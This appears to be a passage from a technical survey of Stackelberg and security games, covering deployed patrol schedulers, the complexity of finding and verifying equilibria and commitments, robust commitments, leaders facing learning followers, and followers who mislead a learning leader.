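Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. ARMOR is based on DOBSS, and its model has the police as the leader and several possible types of attacker. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, to assign marshals to international flights since 2009. The Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT in 2011.

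The algorithm is much easier to evaluate than the security it provides. The comparison of DOBSS with the method that uses one big table concerns speed. A proof that a commitment is optimal applies only to the payoffs entered by experts, who estimated what an attack would be worth to attackers without interviewing any. Attacks on airports are so rare that a few years without one would tell us little, and an attacker deterred by the patrols might go elsewhere. Members of the ARMOR team acknowledged this problem in a 2010 paper with Matthew Taylor, which argued that running times and optimality proofs may be largely irrelevant to how useful a deployed system is. The Los Angeles deployment therefore shows that a police force can run its patrols on a computed mixed strategy, but it gives little evidence about how many attacks this prevents.

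### Several types of attacker

The airport's problem combines patrols with follower types. *Open problem* (Conitzer, October 2026) describes its simplest form, in which each guard protects one target, the attacker strikes one target and there are several possible types of attacker. Conitzer and colleagues have proved that finding the defender's best commitment is NP-hard. They also have an algorithm for finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the defender best responds to the mix of types and every type best responds to the defender. The algorithm seems fast, but nobody has proved whether it always runs in polynomial time.

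For ordinary payoff tables, the best commitment is easy to find and a Nash equilibrium is hard to find, but here the order seems to be reversed. This is probably because a committed defender has to decide which types to steer towards which targets, and these choices interact as they do in the independent set proof. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender only has to protect the targets that the types are attacking, without steering anyone, and more protection always makes a target less attractive to every type.

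Equilibrium selection may not be a problem in these games either. Conitzer cites a 2026 result by OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra that the games' equilibria are interchangeable unless the payoffs contain exact coincidences.

The table below compares how hard the two equilibria are to compute. For the security games, the last column refers to finding a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender.

| Game | Best mixed commitment | Nash equilibrium |
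|---|---|---|
| Two-player payoff table, zero-sum | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two-player payoff table, any payoffs | Polynomial | PPAD-complete; NP-hard to find the best one |
| One follower with several types | NP-hard, even to approximate | PPAD-hard |
| Two followers who play a Nash equilibrium | NP-hard, even to approximate | PPAD-complete to approximate, FIXP-complete to solve exactly |
| Turn-taking tree, no chance, one follower | Polynomial | Polynomial |
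| Turn-taking tree with chance | NP-hard, but easy to approximate; polynomial with signals | Polynomial |
| Tree with simultaneous moves | NP-hard; polynomial with signals | PPAD-complete |
| Many paths to one position, no chance | NP-hard without memory, polynomial with it | Polynomial |
| Follower who dislikes risk | NP-hard, even within a small constant | PPAD-hard |
| Security game, one target per guard | Polynomial | Polynomial |
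| Security game, three or more targets per guard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Security game, attacker strikes several targets | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Security game, several attacker types | NP-hard | Open, with an algorithm that seems fast |

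## Checking a proposed equilibrium

Checking a proposed equilibrium is often far easier than finding one, but the difficulty depends on the claim being checked. For a Nash equilibrium, one might check whether any player would gain by switching strategies, whether an exact equilibrium is nearby, or whether some other equilibrium is better. For a Stackelberg commitment, one would check whether the follower's reply is a best response, whether another commitment would give the leader a higher payoff, and how much the leader loses if the follower replies slightly differently.

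### Computing the regrets

In a two-player game, the checker first lists what each row would earn against the column player's mixture, and what each column would earn against the row player's mixture. Li and Li define a player's regret as the largest payoff in that player's list minus what the player's own mixture earns. The checker doesn't need to test mixed deviations, because no mixture earns more than the best pure action.

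With $n$ actions per player, this check takes $4n^2 + 4n - 2$ additions, subtractions, multiplications and comparisons. For 100 actions, that is about 40,000 operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

The inspection game has only one equilibrium, in which the leader audits with probability 1/3 and the follower violates with probability 1/4. Suppose someone proposes 0.3 for both probabilities.

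| | Payoff of each action | Payoff of the mixture | Regret | Regret as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Audit −1.3, No audit −1.5 | −1.44 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| Follower | Comply 0, Violate 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.023 |

The proposal is therefore a 0.028-approximate equilibrium.

Solvers usually return decimals, and rounding alone creates some regret. If the leader audits with probability 0.333 and the follower violates with probability 0.25, the follower's regret is 0.00075. To find out whether the decimals approximate an exact equilibrium, the checker can take the actions played with positive probability, solve the linear equations for them in fractions, and recompute the regrets. In this example, the probabilities become 1/3 and 1/4, and both regrets are exactly zero.

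### Games too large for a table

The check is easy because the payoff table is part of the input. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies games with many rounds and a compact set of rules instead of a table. Each strategy is a small machine that chooses moves at random as play proceeds. Checking a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists. In the proof, one player can do better than their proposed strategy only if a certain long computation accepts, so the checker has to determine whether it does.

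A checker can sometimes ignore most of a large game. The details of part of a game tree don't matter if the proposed strategies never reach it and no player could earn enough there to gain by deviating. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) develops certificates that prove an exact or approximate equilibrium from the explored part of a tree. In its experiments, many very large games and even some infinite ones had small certificates, but some classes of games do not have them.

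An exact check can require far more information than an approximate one. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Goldberg and Turchetta, 2014) studies games in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action and not on who they are. In one example, half of the $n$ players want to be in the majority and half in the minority. At least half of the players must mix in any exact equilibrium, so the number choosing the first action can take many values. The checker needs the payoffs for each of these values, since changing any one of those payoffs could stop a player from being indifferent.

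Suppose each player chooses between two actions, and a player's own choice affects their payoff only by changing the total number of players choosing each action. If everyone mixes evenly, each player's regret is at most about $0.87/\sqrt{n-1}$, because one player's switch barely changes the distribution of the totals. With 10,001 players that is less than 0.009, and the checker doesn't need to look at any payoffs.

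### Low regret does not mean closeness

An outcome with small regrets can be far from any equilibrium. Suppose the row player gets 0.5 from Up and 0.49 from Down, whatever the column player does. The column player gets 1 from Left if the row player chooses Up, 1 from Right if the row player chooses Down, and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is Up and Left. At Down and Right, the row player's regret is 0.01 and the column player's is 0, yet neither plays their equilibrium action. Shrinking the difference between the row player's two payoffs makes the regret as small as we like without bringing the two outcomes any closer.

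In a three-player game, a strategy profile can have tiny regret and still be far from every exact equilibrium. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes three-player games of size proportional to $n$ with approximate equilibria whose regret is $1/2^{2^{cn}}$ for some constant $c$, but which differ from every exact equilibrium by almost 1 in the probability of some action. The regret can be this small because a three-player game can multiply probabilities, so a small game can square a number repeatedly. Ten squarings turn 1/2 into $2^{-1024}$, which is less than $10^{-308}$.

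The converse does hold. A profile close enough to an exact equilibrium always has low regret, because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities.

Regret is therefore the right test of whether the players have a reason to switch, but it doesn't support a prediction of how often they will choose each action. In games with three or more players, Yannakakis reports that estimating an action's probability in some exact equilibrium with an error below 1/2 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. When he wrote, nobody knew whether that problem was in NP.

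### Equilibria that fractions cannot express

The three-player game with the equilibrium probability $\sqrt{2} - 1$ is not the only one of its kind. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) traces such games back to Nash, who gave an example based on poker in 1951 that he had worked out with Lloyd Shapley. Goldberg and Turchetta give one with just two actions per player, in which the players choose their first action with probabilities

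$$\frac{\sqrt{241}-7}{12}, \quad \frac{\sqrt{241}-7}{16}, \quad \frac{23-\sqrt{241}}{36}.$$

When the equilibrium probabilities are rounded to 0.71, 0.53 and 0.21, each player's regret is below 0.001 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. No fractions make all three regrets zero. For an exact check, one can substitute the expressions with $\sqrt{241}$ into the equations that make each player indifferent and confirm that both sides are equal. In larger games the polynomials behind such expressions can become unmanageable, and a checker usually has to settle for low regret.

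### Proving that an equilibrium is the best

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) uses an earlier version of the formula game described in the section on approximate equilibria. Both players falling back is always an equilibrium, and a better equilibrium exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

One can prove that falling back is not the best equilibrium by presenting a better one, which anyone can check by computing regrets. Proving that it is the best requires showing that no assignment satisfies the formula. If this could be proved briefly whenever it is true, that would again imply that NP equals co-NP.

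The same difficulty arises in proving that an equilibrium is unique. The game built from a formula has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus the fallback, so counting equilibria is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. For example, the formula "1 or 2, and 2 or 3" has five satisfying assignments, so its game, with 12 actions per player, has six equilibria.

Correlated equilibria sometimes provide a short proof that a Nash equilibrium is the best, meaning that it has the highest total payoff, or that it is unique. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so none can have a higher total payoff than the best correlated equilibrium, which a linear program finds. A Nash equilibrium that reaches this limit must therefore be the best. If the best Nash equilibrium falls short of the limit, this method can't prove that it is the best. In the inspection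 game, the inequalities for correlated equilibrium have only one solution, which proves that the Nash equilibrium is unique.

A checker may also ask whether an equilibrium survives rare mistakes. An equilibrium is perfect if there is at least one pattern of vanishingly rare mistakes under which every player's strategy is still a best response. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that checking this is NP-hard in three-player games, even if every player uses a single action and all three always receive the same payoff.

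### Proving that a commitment is optimal

We check the follower's reply to a commitment by computing the follower's payoff from each action against that commitment and confirming that no action gives a higher payoff than the reply. Under the strong tie-breaking rule, we also check that no reply equally good for the follower gives the leader a higher payoff.

Whether the commitment itself is optimal depends on every other commitment the leader could have made. With one follower and a written-out table, linear programming supplies a short proof. As before, $a_{ij}$ is the leader's payoff and $b_{ij}$ the follower's in row $i$ and column $j$. To prove that the leader can't get more than $v$, it is enough to find, for each column $j$, non-negative numbers $\lambda_k$ such that

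$$a_{ij} + \sum_{k \ne j} \lambda_k (b_{ij} - b_{ik}) \le v \quad \text{for every row } i.$$

If column $j$ is a best response to a commitment, the average of $b_{ij} - b_{ik}$ over the leader's rows is at least zero for every $k$, so the sum can't lower the average of the left-hand side. The leader's expected payoff is therefore at most $v$. The numbers $\lambda_k$ come from the dual solutions of the linear programs for the best commitment, which standard solvers return along with the optimal commitment.

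The claim in the inspection game is that the leader can't get more than −1/3. For Comply, $\lambda = 1/3$ gives $-1 + 2/3$ for Audit and $0 - 1/3$ for No audit, both equal to −1/3. For Violate, $\lambda = 0$ gives −2 and −5, both lower. Auditing a third of the time achieves −1/3, so it is optimal. For a 100-by-100 table, a proof of this kind consists of 9,900 numbers, and checking it takes about a million multiplications.

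### With several follower types

If the follower may be one of several types, we can still use a commitment to prove that the leader can get at least some amount $v$, by working out each type's reply and averaging the leader's payoffs over the types. Proving that the leader can't do better is harder, because the method above would need a separate set of numbers for every combination of the types' replies, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types.

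A much shorter kind of proof is unlikely to exist for all such games. This is an inference from the independent set game of Letchford and colleagues, in which playing the vertices of a largest independent set with equal probability is an optimal commitment. A short proof that this commitment is optimal would also be a short proof that the graph has no larger independent set, so if every game had such a proof, NP would equal co-NP.

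A mixed-integer solver reports the best commitment it has found and an upper limit on the payoff from any commitment. If the best commitment's payoff equals that limit, the commitment is optimal, up to numerical error. But confirming the limit independently requires rechecking every group of combinations the solver discarded, and there may be exponentially many.

If two followers may settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the leader, even proving that the leader gets *at least* $v$ can be hard, because the proof must rule out every equilibrium between them that gives the leader less than $v$.

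### Commitments that depend on a tie

An optimal commitment can give the leader a low payoff if it leaves the follower indifferent between responses. In the two-by-two commitment game, the optimal commitment is the even mixture, which gives the leader either 2.5 or 0.5, depending on how the follower breaks the tie.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen proved in *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026) that optimal mixed commitments almost always have this fragility. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader a strictly lower payoff. If we draw both players' payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

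The leader's payoff is linear within each region of commitments that share a best response. From a mixed commitment strictly inside a region, the leader could move slightly in either of two opposite directions, and at least one of these moves would give a payoff at least as high. So if the optimum is unique and mixed, it must lie where regions meet, and the follower has at least two best responses there. Except by exact coincidence, these responses give the leader different payoffs.

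The drop is usually not negligible either. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the drop is no more than $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a tie for the follower is also a tie for the leader.

This instability hardly affects how much the leader can earn. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in games without exact coincidences among the payoffs. In those games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff by moving slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) uses this to explain why an indifferent follower complies in equilibrium. If the follower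 didn't comply, the leader could induce compliance by inspecting very slightly more often, so the leader would have no best commitment.

A small shift in the leader's commitment doesn't always work when players dislike risk. In an example from Sinha, the follower wants to match the leader's action, and the leader wants the follower to hedge between two actions that pay off in different weather. If the leader mixes evenly, the follower is indifferent. The outcome is then worth 0.5 to the leader if the follower also mixes evenly. At any other commitment, the follower picks a single action, which is worth about 0.38 to a leader with $\theta = 1$ in the entropic utility described earlier.

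### Robust commitments

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium that protects the leader against followers who don't reply quite optimally. The follower may choose any reply whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below its best, and the leader maximises its own payoff against whichever of these replies is worst for the leader. The table applies this to the two-by-two game with $\delta = 0.05$.

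| Probability of Up | Follower's advantage from Right | Leader gets if the follower best responds | Leader's worst case with $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 (0.5 if the tie goes the other way) | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.475 | 0.05 | 2.475 | 2.475 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The robust choice is 0.475, which lowers the leader's payoff by 0.025. In general, the loss depends on how strongly the leader can steer the follower. Suppose that for every follower action, the leader has a commitment that makes that action better for the follower than any other by at least $\Delta$. If $\delta < \Delta$, the leader can then mix its optimal commitment and the commitment that most favours the desired reply, with weights $1 - \delta/\Delta$ and $\delta/\Delta$. This makes the desired reply at least $\delta$ better for the follower than any other, and with payoffs between 0 and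 1 the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$.

Pita et al. had proposed a similar method in 2010, but a best commitment may not exist under their rule for replies exactly at the boundary. Gan et al. exclude those replies, and their robust equilibrium always exists.

To check what a robust commitment guarantees, we only need to list the follower's near-best replies and take the one that is worst for the leader. Finding the best such commitment is NP-hard, even within an error of $1/(2n)$ for a follower with $n$ actions. Gan and colleagues give an exact method that takes time proportional to $2^n$ and a quasi-polynomial method for any fixed accuracy. Solving the ordinary game instead can give a much worse result. In one of their examples, both the ordinary optimal commitment and the one that assumes the worst possible reply fall at least 1/4 of the payoff range short of the robust optimum.

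The leader can choose $\delta$ based on the size of the errors it expects. If each entry in its table of follower payoffs may be wrong by up to $e$, a follower who best responds to the true payoffs will pick a reply whose payoff, computed from the table, is at most $2e$ below the best one, so any $\delta$ above $2e$ is large enough.

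## Leading a follower whose payoffs are unknown or who is learning

A robust commitment protects a leader whose estimates of the follower's payoffs are slightly wrong. A leader with no estimates can eventually find the best commitment by trying different ones and watching the replies, if the follower always plays its best response. Leading is harder when the follower adapts to past rounds or chooses its replies to mislead the leader.

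### Learning a commitment from replies

In the inspection game, suppose the leader doesn't know what the firm gains from an uncaught violation or loses from a caught one. The firm violates if there are no audits and complies if audits are certain, so its behaviour changes at some audit rate in between. The leader can narrow down this threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the firm complies at a rate of 1/2, violates at 1/4 and complies at 3/8, and three more trials put the threshold between 21/64 and 22/64. The only fraction in that range with a denominator below 35 is 1/3, so if the firm's gain and loss are whole numbers that add up to less than 35, the threshold is exactly 1/3.

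With more actions, the leader's mixtures still divide into one region for each follower reply, and the borders between regions are flat. Letchford and colleagues give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's most likely action, so the three regions meet at the even mixture. The leader's best commitment is half Up and half Middle, which is on the border between the Left and Centre regions and gives the leader a payoff of 2.

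To find the regions from replies alone, Letchford and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Try random commitments until every reply has turned up.
2. For each reply, record the area where it could still be a best response. At the start, this is the whole space of commitments.
3. Try a commitment that lies in two of these areas. The reply differs from at least one of the two candidates, so draw a line to a known commitment that produces that candidate. The line crosses a border that the search has not yet found, and halving it locates a point on that border.
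4. Halve several short lines around that point to find more points on the border, until there are enough to determine all of it.
5. Shrink the two areas accordingly, and go back to step 3 until no areas overlap.

Step 3 starts from an overlap because a line between two known commitments may run through a third region. In the example, a line from the Left region to the Right region can pass through Centre, and halving it may only find a border the leader already knows. Once the leader knows all the borders, the usual linear programs give the best commitment.

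### How many trials it takes

If the leader has $d$ actions, the follower has $k$, and $L$ measures the number of digits needed to write down the solution, this method takes

$$O(Fk\log k + dk^2L)$$

trials, where $1/F$ is the share of the space that the smallest region takes up. The first term is the cost of the random search, which can be very large. Suppose a firm gains 999,999 from an uncaught violation and loses 1 from a caught one. It complies only if the audit rate is at least 0.999999, and a leader trying random rates would need about a million trials to see it comply even once.

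Trying the extreme commitment, auditing with certainty, would reveal this region at once. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) builds its algorithm on this idea. After separating the replies it has seen so far, the algorithm tries every corner of each remaining area. If all the corners of an area produce the same reply, so does every commitment between them. If one corner produces a new reply, the algorithm has found another region. The number of trials is at most about $dk^2L + k\binom{d+k}{d}$, which is polynomial if either player has a fixed number of actions. For ten follower actions, the corner term is 660 if the leader has two actions and about 1.8 million if it has ten.

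Peng and colleagues also prove that every method needs a number of trials exponential in $d$ in the worst case. In their example, one of the follower's replies is worth a great deal to the leader, but it is a best response only when the leader's commitment is very close to an even mix over one particular half of the leader's actions. With 20 actions there are 184,756 possible halves, and testing one gives no information about the others.

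Security games are easier because the defender needs only one trial to check whether an attacker who strikes one target might prefer another that it has not yet struck. The defender protects the known target as heavily as that target's area allows and leaves the untested targets unguarded. If the attacker still strikes the known target, no commitment in that area would make it prefer an untested one. For $n$ targets, this method takes about $n^3L$ trials in total, compared with $n^{6.5}L$ for an earlier method. The computation between trials can still be hard.

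Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found problems with the algorithm of Peng and colleagues. The algorithm assumes that an indifferent follower gives whichever reply it needs, and that the borders never coincide. Even when both assumptions hold, it can fail because it may search a line that lies entirely within one region. It can also take exponentially many trials if a random starting commitment is extremely close to a border.

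Their algorithm draws its random commitments from a grid and tries points just inside each corner instead of the corner itself. A random commitment that falls exactly on a border can stop the algorithm from finishing. A finer grid makes this less likely but requires more trials. For a failure probability of at most $\zeta$, the algorithm needs about $k^2\left(d^7L\log(1/\zeta) + \binom{d+k}{d}\right)$ trials, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With ten leader actions, $d^7$ is already ten million, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of trials grows than for planning a search.

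### Followers who learn from past rounds

In these searches, the follower knows the leader's mixed strategy before every reply. In a repeated game, a follower may see only the leader's past actions and adjust to them, as many learning algorithms do.

If the leader plays $i_t$ and the learner plays $j_t$ in round $t$, the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( u_2(i_t, \pi(j_t)) - u_2(i_t, j_t) \big),$$

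where $\pi$ replaces every action with the same single action. The learner therefore compares its total payoff with what it would have earned by always playing its best fixed action. A **no-regret** algorithm keeps the expected value of this quantity growing more slowly than $T$, whatever the leader does, so the average regret per round tends to zero. *Swap regret* uses the same formula but lets $\pi$ choose a different replacement for each action. For example, $\pi$ could play Right in every round where the learner played Left, and keep the other rounds as they were. A **no-swap-regret** algorithm keeps this larger quantity growing more slowly than $T$ too.

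*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can secure almost its Stackelberg payoff per round, on average, against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. Here, an action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the leader can do.

In the two-by-two commitment game, the leader can play Up with probability 0.49 in every round. Right is then better for the learner by 0.02, so each round of Left adds 0.02 to its expected regret. If the regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, the learner has played Left in at most about 50,000 rounds. The leader's average payoff is then at least about 2.39, compared with 2.5 from the best commitment and 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

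A leader facing a learning follower only has to keep playing the same mixed strategy, because the follower responds to the leader's past play. The leader doesn't need a binding contract or a way to announce the strategy.

A leader facing two or more learners may get less than its Stackelberg payoff. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners. It also shows that the leader can still secure the payoff it would get if the learners replied to its commitment with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

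### Taking more than the Stackelberg payoff

A leader can do better against some learners than it would with its best commitment. Many popular no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng, Schneider and Sivan construct a game in which the leader can exploit this. In the version below, 0.01 stands for a small positive number.

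| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's best commitment gives it a payoff of 0. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower picks Middle and the leader loses 2. Otherwise, no reply gives the leader more than 0.

Now suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds, after which the learner's totals are 5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. The leader then switches to Bottom. Left falls behind Right after about five rounds, while Middle needs all 500 rounds to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half. The leader gets 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

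The learner ends with a total payoff of about 0, and no fixed action would have done better, so it has almost no regret. But its swap regret is about 495, because Middle would have given it a payoff of 1 in each round where it played Right.

A leader can't average much more than its Stackelberg payoff against a no-swap-regret learner. Over the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, that action must be nearly a best response to the leader's average mixture, or the learner would have high swap regret. The leader's average payoff in those rounds is therefore about what it could get by committing to that mixture, which is at most the Stackelberg payoff. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also applies to no-regret learners in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

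How quickly a leader can find its best commitment without knowing the follower's payoffs also depends on how the follower learns. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, describe a game in which this takes a polynomial number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner but an exponential number against mean-based ones. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so before each new trial the leader may have to play long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds.

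### Computing the best play against a known learner

Even a leader who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule still has to find a good sequence of actions, because each action changes the learner's later replies. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no polynomial-time method can always come within $cT$ of the best sequence's payoff over $T$ rounds against a mean-based learner. Earlier work had proved this for multiplicative weights, with a leader who uses a single action in each round. The new theorem covers any fixed deterministic learner that meets a precise version of the mean-based condition. It still holds if the leader can mix in every round and its payoff is compared only with that of the best sequence of single actions.

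The proof turns a graph into a game. For each vertex, the learner has one action and the leader has two, one that activates the vertex and one that harvests it. Activating a vertex raises the total of the learner's action for it. Harvesting the vertex lowers that total by 1, and gives the leader a payoff of 1 if the learner plays that action. The learner also has an alarm action for each edge, whose total rises when the leader activates either end. If the leader activates both ends, the alarm's total exceeds the others and the learner plays it, which gives the leader nothing. The leader can therefore gain only from an independent set, meaning a set of vertices with no edges between them, and a nearly optimal plan would reveal a large one.

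These games are artificial and grow with the number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover a small fixed game played for a very long time. The constant $c$ is at most 1/48 when the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so methods that lose a few per cent per round might still be fast.

In a zero-sum game, the leader can do nearly as well as possible by computing the learner's mixture for the coming round and playing a best response to it. This earns at least the value of the game in every round, and no sequence of actions can earn more per round, on average, than that value plus the learner's average regret. The rule requires only a no-regret learner whose next mixture the leader can compute quickly.

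Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also study the small gains above the value of the game that remain available to the leader. While the learner is still giving up its bad actions, the leader gains an amount proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the learner's adjustments. Games such as rock-paper-scissors have no bad actions, but the leader can gain about $\eta T$ from the learner's delayed reactions. Against a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, the leader can make both gains without mixing.

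The table shows what a leader who knows the payoffs and the learner's rule can expect. Some cases in general games are easy because Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that the leader cannot beat its best commitment in these cases, and it can find that commitment by linear programming.

| Game and learner | Most the leader can get per round | Finding a nearly best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game, no-regret learner | About the value of the game | Easy, with a best response each round |
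| Any game, no-swap-regret learner | About the Stackelberg payoff | Easy, by repeating the best commitment with a slight shift |
| Any game, no-regret learner with two actions | About the Stackelberg payoff | Easy, in the same way |
| Any game, mean-based learner with many actions | Sometimes well above the Stackelberg payoff | NP-hard, even within a small constant loss per round |

### Followers who mislead the leader

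Now suppose the follower anticipates how the leader will use its replies. In the two-by-two commitment game, if the follower answers every commitment with Left, the leader's payoff equals its probability of playing Up. A learning leader therefore settles on Up, and each player gets 1. If the follower had replied honestly, the leader would have learned to mix Up and Down evenly, and the leader would have received 2.5 and the follower 0.5. The deception doubles the follower's payoff and lowers the leader's by 1.5 per round.

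The leader can't detect the deception from the replies alone, because a follower who really preferred Left in every case would reply the same way. A leader that uses a no-regret algorithm has the same problem. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that if the follower replies by a fixed rule, such a leader will learn the action that has the highest payoff for the leader under that rule, and the follower can choose the rule to its own advantage.

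*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how far a follower can mislead a leader who learns from its replies. The follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself against any reply. To do this, the follower gives the desired reply to the commitment in that outcome and answers every other commitment with whatever is worst for the leader. The leader might notice if no payoff table could explain these replies, but the follower can achieve just as much by replying as if its payoffs came from a fake table, and it can compute the best such table in polynomial time.

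The leader's maximin payoff in the two-by-two game is 1, which is all it gets if the follower always plays Left. But the follower could also get 1 from Down and Right, which gives the leader 2. To reach that outcome, the follower would have to act as if Left gave it 1 against Up and 0 against Down, while Right always gave it 0. The leader would then learn that the follower plays Right only if Down is certain, and would commit to Down. The follower gets 1 from either deception, so the leader gets 1 or 2 depending on which one the follower chooses.

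Gan and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception in a security game is always to pretend that the game is zero-sum, according to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023). The defender, who is the leader, then gets only its maximin payoff.

### Pretending to be another type

A follower can lie in fewer ways if the leader knows that it must be one of a few types. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who knows every type's payoffs and probability but not which type it faces. The leader publishes a policy that lists a commitment and a reply for each type. The follower then picks a type and behaves exactly as that type would.

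In their example, a ranger guards one of two areas and a poacher hunts in one of them. The poacher is one of two equally likely types, whose payoffs are shown after the ranger's.

| Ranger guards, poacher hunts | Ranger | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1, area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should guard area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger should guard each area half the time, which gives both players 0. But a type A poacher who imitates type B faces the even patrol and gets 1 from hunting in area 1, so the ranger gets 0 against either type.

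The ranger can prevent this by guarding area 1 just over half the time against type B, so that type B prefers to hunt in area 2. A type A poacher who imitates type B must then also hunt in area 2 and loses about 1/3, so type A has no reason to lie. The ranger's average payoff is about 0.2475, almost the 0.25 it would get if both types were honest. The leader benefits here from breaking a tie against itself, because the less favourable reply makes type B less attractive to imitate.

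If followers were honest about their types, the leader could solve each type's game separately. If they can lie, and there are $\tau$ types and non-negative payoffs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more than a $1/\tau$ share of the best policy's payoff unless P = NP. This holds even if the follower has only three actions, and whether or not the policy must give every type a reason to be honest. The proofs reduce from the independent set problem, with one type for each vertex of a graph. In the version that requires honesty, the leader profits from a type only by offering it something that the types of neighbouring vertices would want to claim. The leader can guarantee a $1/\tau$ share by finding the best policy for each type in turn and keeping the best of them. For a fixed number of types, the leader can find the best policy in polynomial time.

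Randomising over commitments recovers some of the loss. In another example from Gan and colleagues, a guard protects one of two targets, and gets 1 for choosing the target that the attacker strikes and −1 otherwise. The attacker is equally likely to be one of three types: one has payoffs opposite to the guard's, one wants only target 1, and one wants only target 2. The guard must split its time evenly against the opposed type and expect it to strike a particular target, say target 1. The type that wants target 1 can then pretend to be the opposed type and find its target unguarded half the time. Without randomising over commitments, the guard gets at most 1/3 on average.

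Now a coin toss decides which target an attacker must strike after claiming to be the opposed type. The other two types would each have an even chance of having to strike a target they don't want if they made that claim, so they are better off being honest. The guard gets 1 from each of them and 0 from the opposed type, an average of 2/3.

If the policy must make honesty optimal for every type, the leader can find the best randomised policy by solving a linear program. Without that requirement, a randomised policy might do better, but approximating the best one is again NP-hard. In simulations with random payoffs, the best policies earned the leader nearly as much as honest followers would have, even when the policies had to make honesty optimal.

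A follower's deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower can pretend that it likes to cooperate. The leader then commits to cooperating, and both players do better than if they had both defected.

### How patient and well informed the follower is

The results differ mainly in what they assume about the players.

| Result | What the follower cares about | What the follower knows | What the leader knows |
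|---|---|---|---|
| Finding regions by trial | Its payoff in the current round | Its own payoffs and the leader's current mixture | Its own payoffs |
| Securing the Stackelberg payoff from a learner | Nothing beyond its learning rule | Its own payoffs from past rounds | Both players' payoffs |
| Planning against a known learner | Nothing beyond its learning rule | Its own payoffs from past rounds | Both players' payoffs and the rule |
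| Faking a payoff table | Its payoff once the leader has stopped learning | Both players' payoffs | Its own payoffs, and it trusts the replies |
| Imitating another type | Its payoff under the leader's policy | The policy and every type's payoffs | Every type's payoffs and probability |

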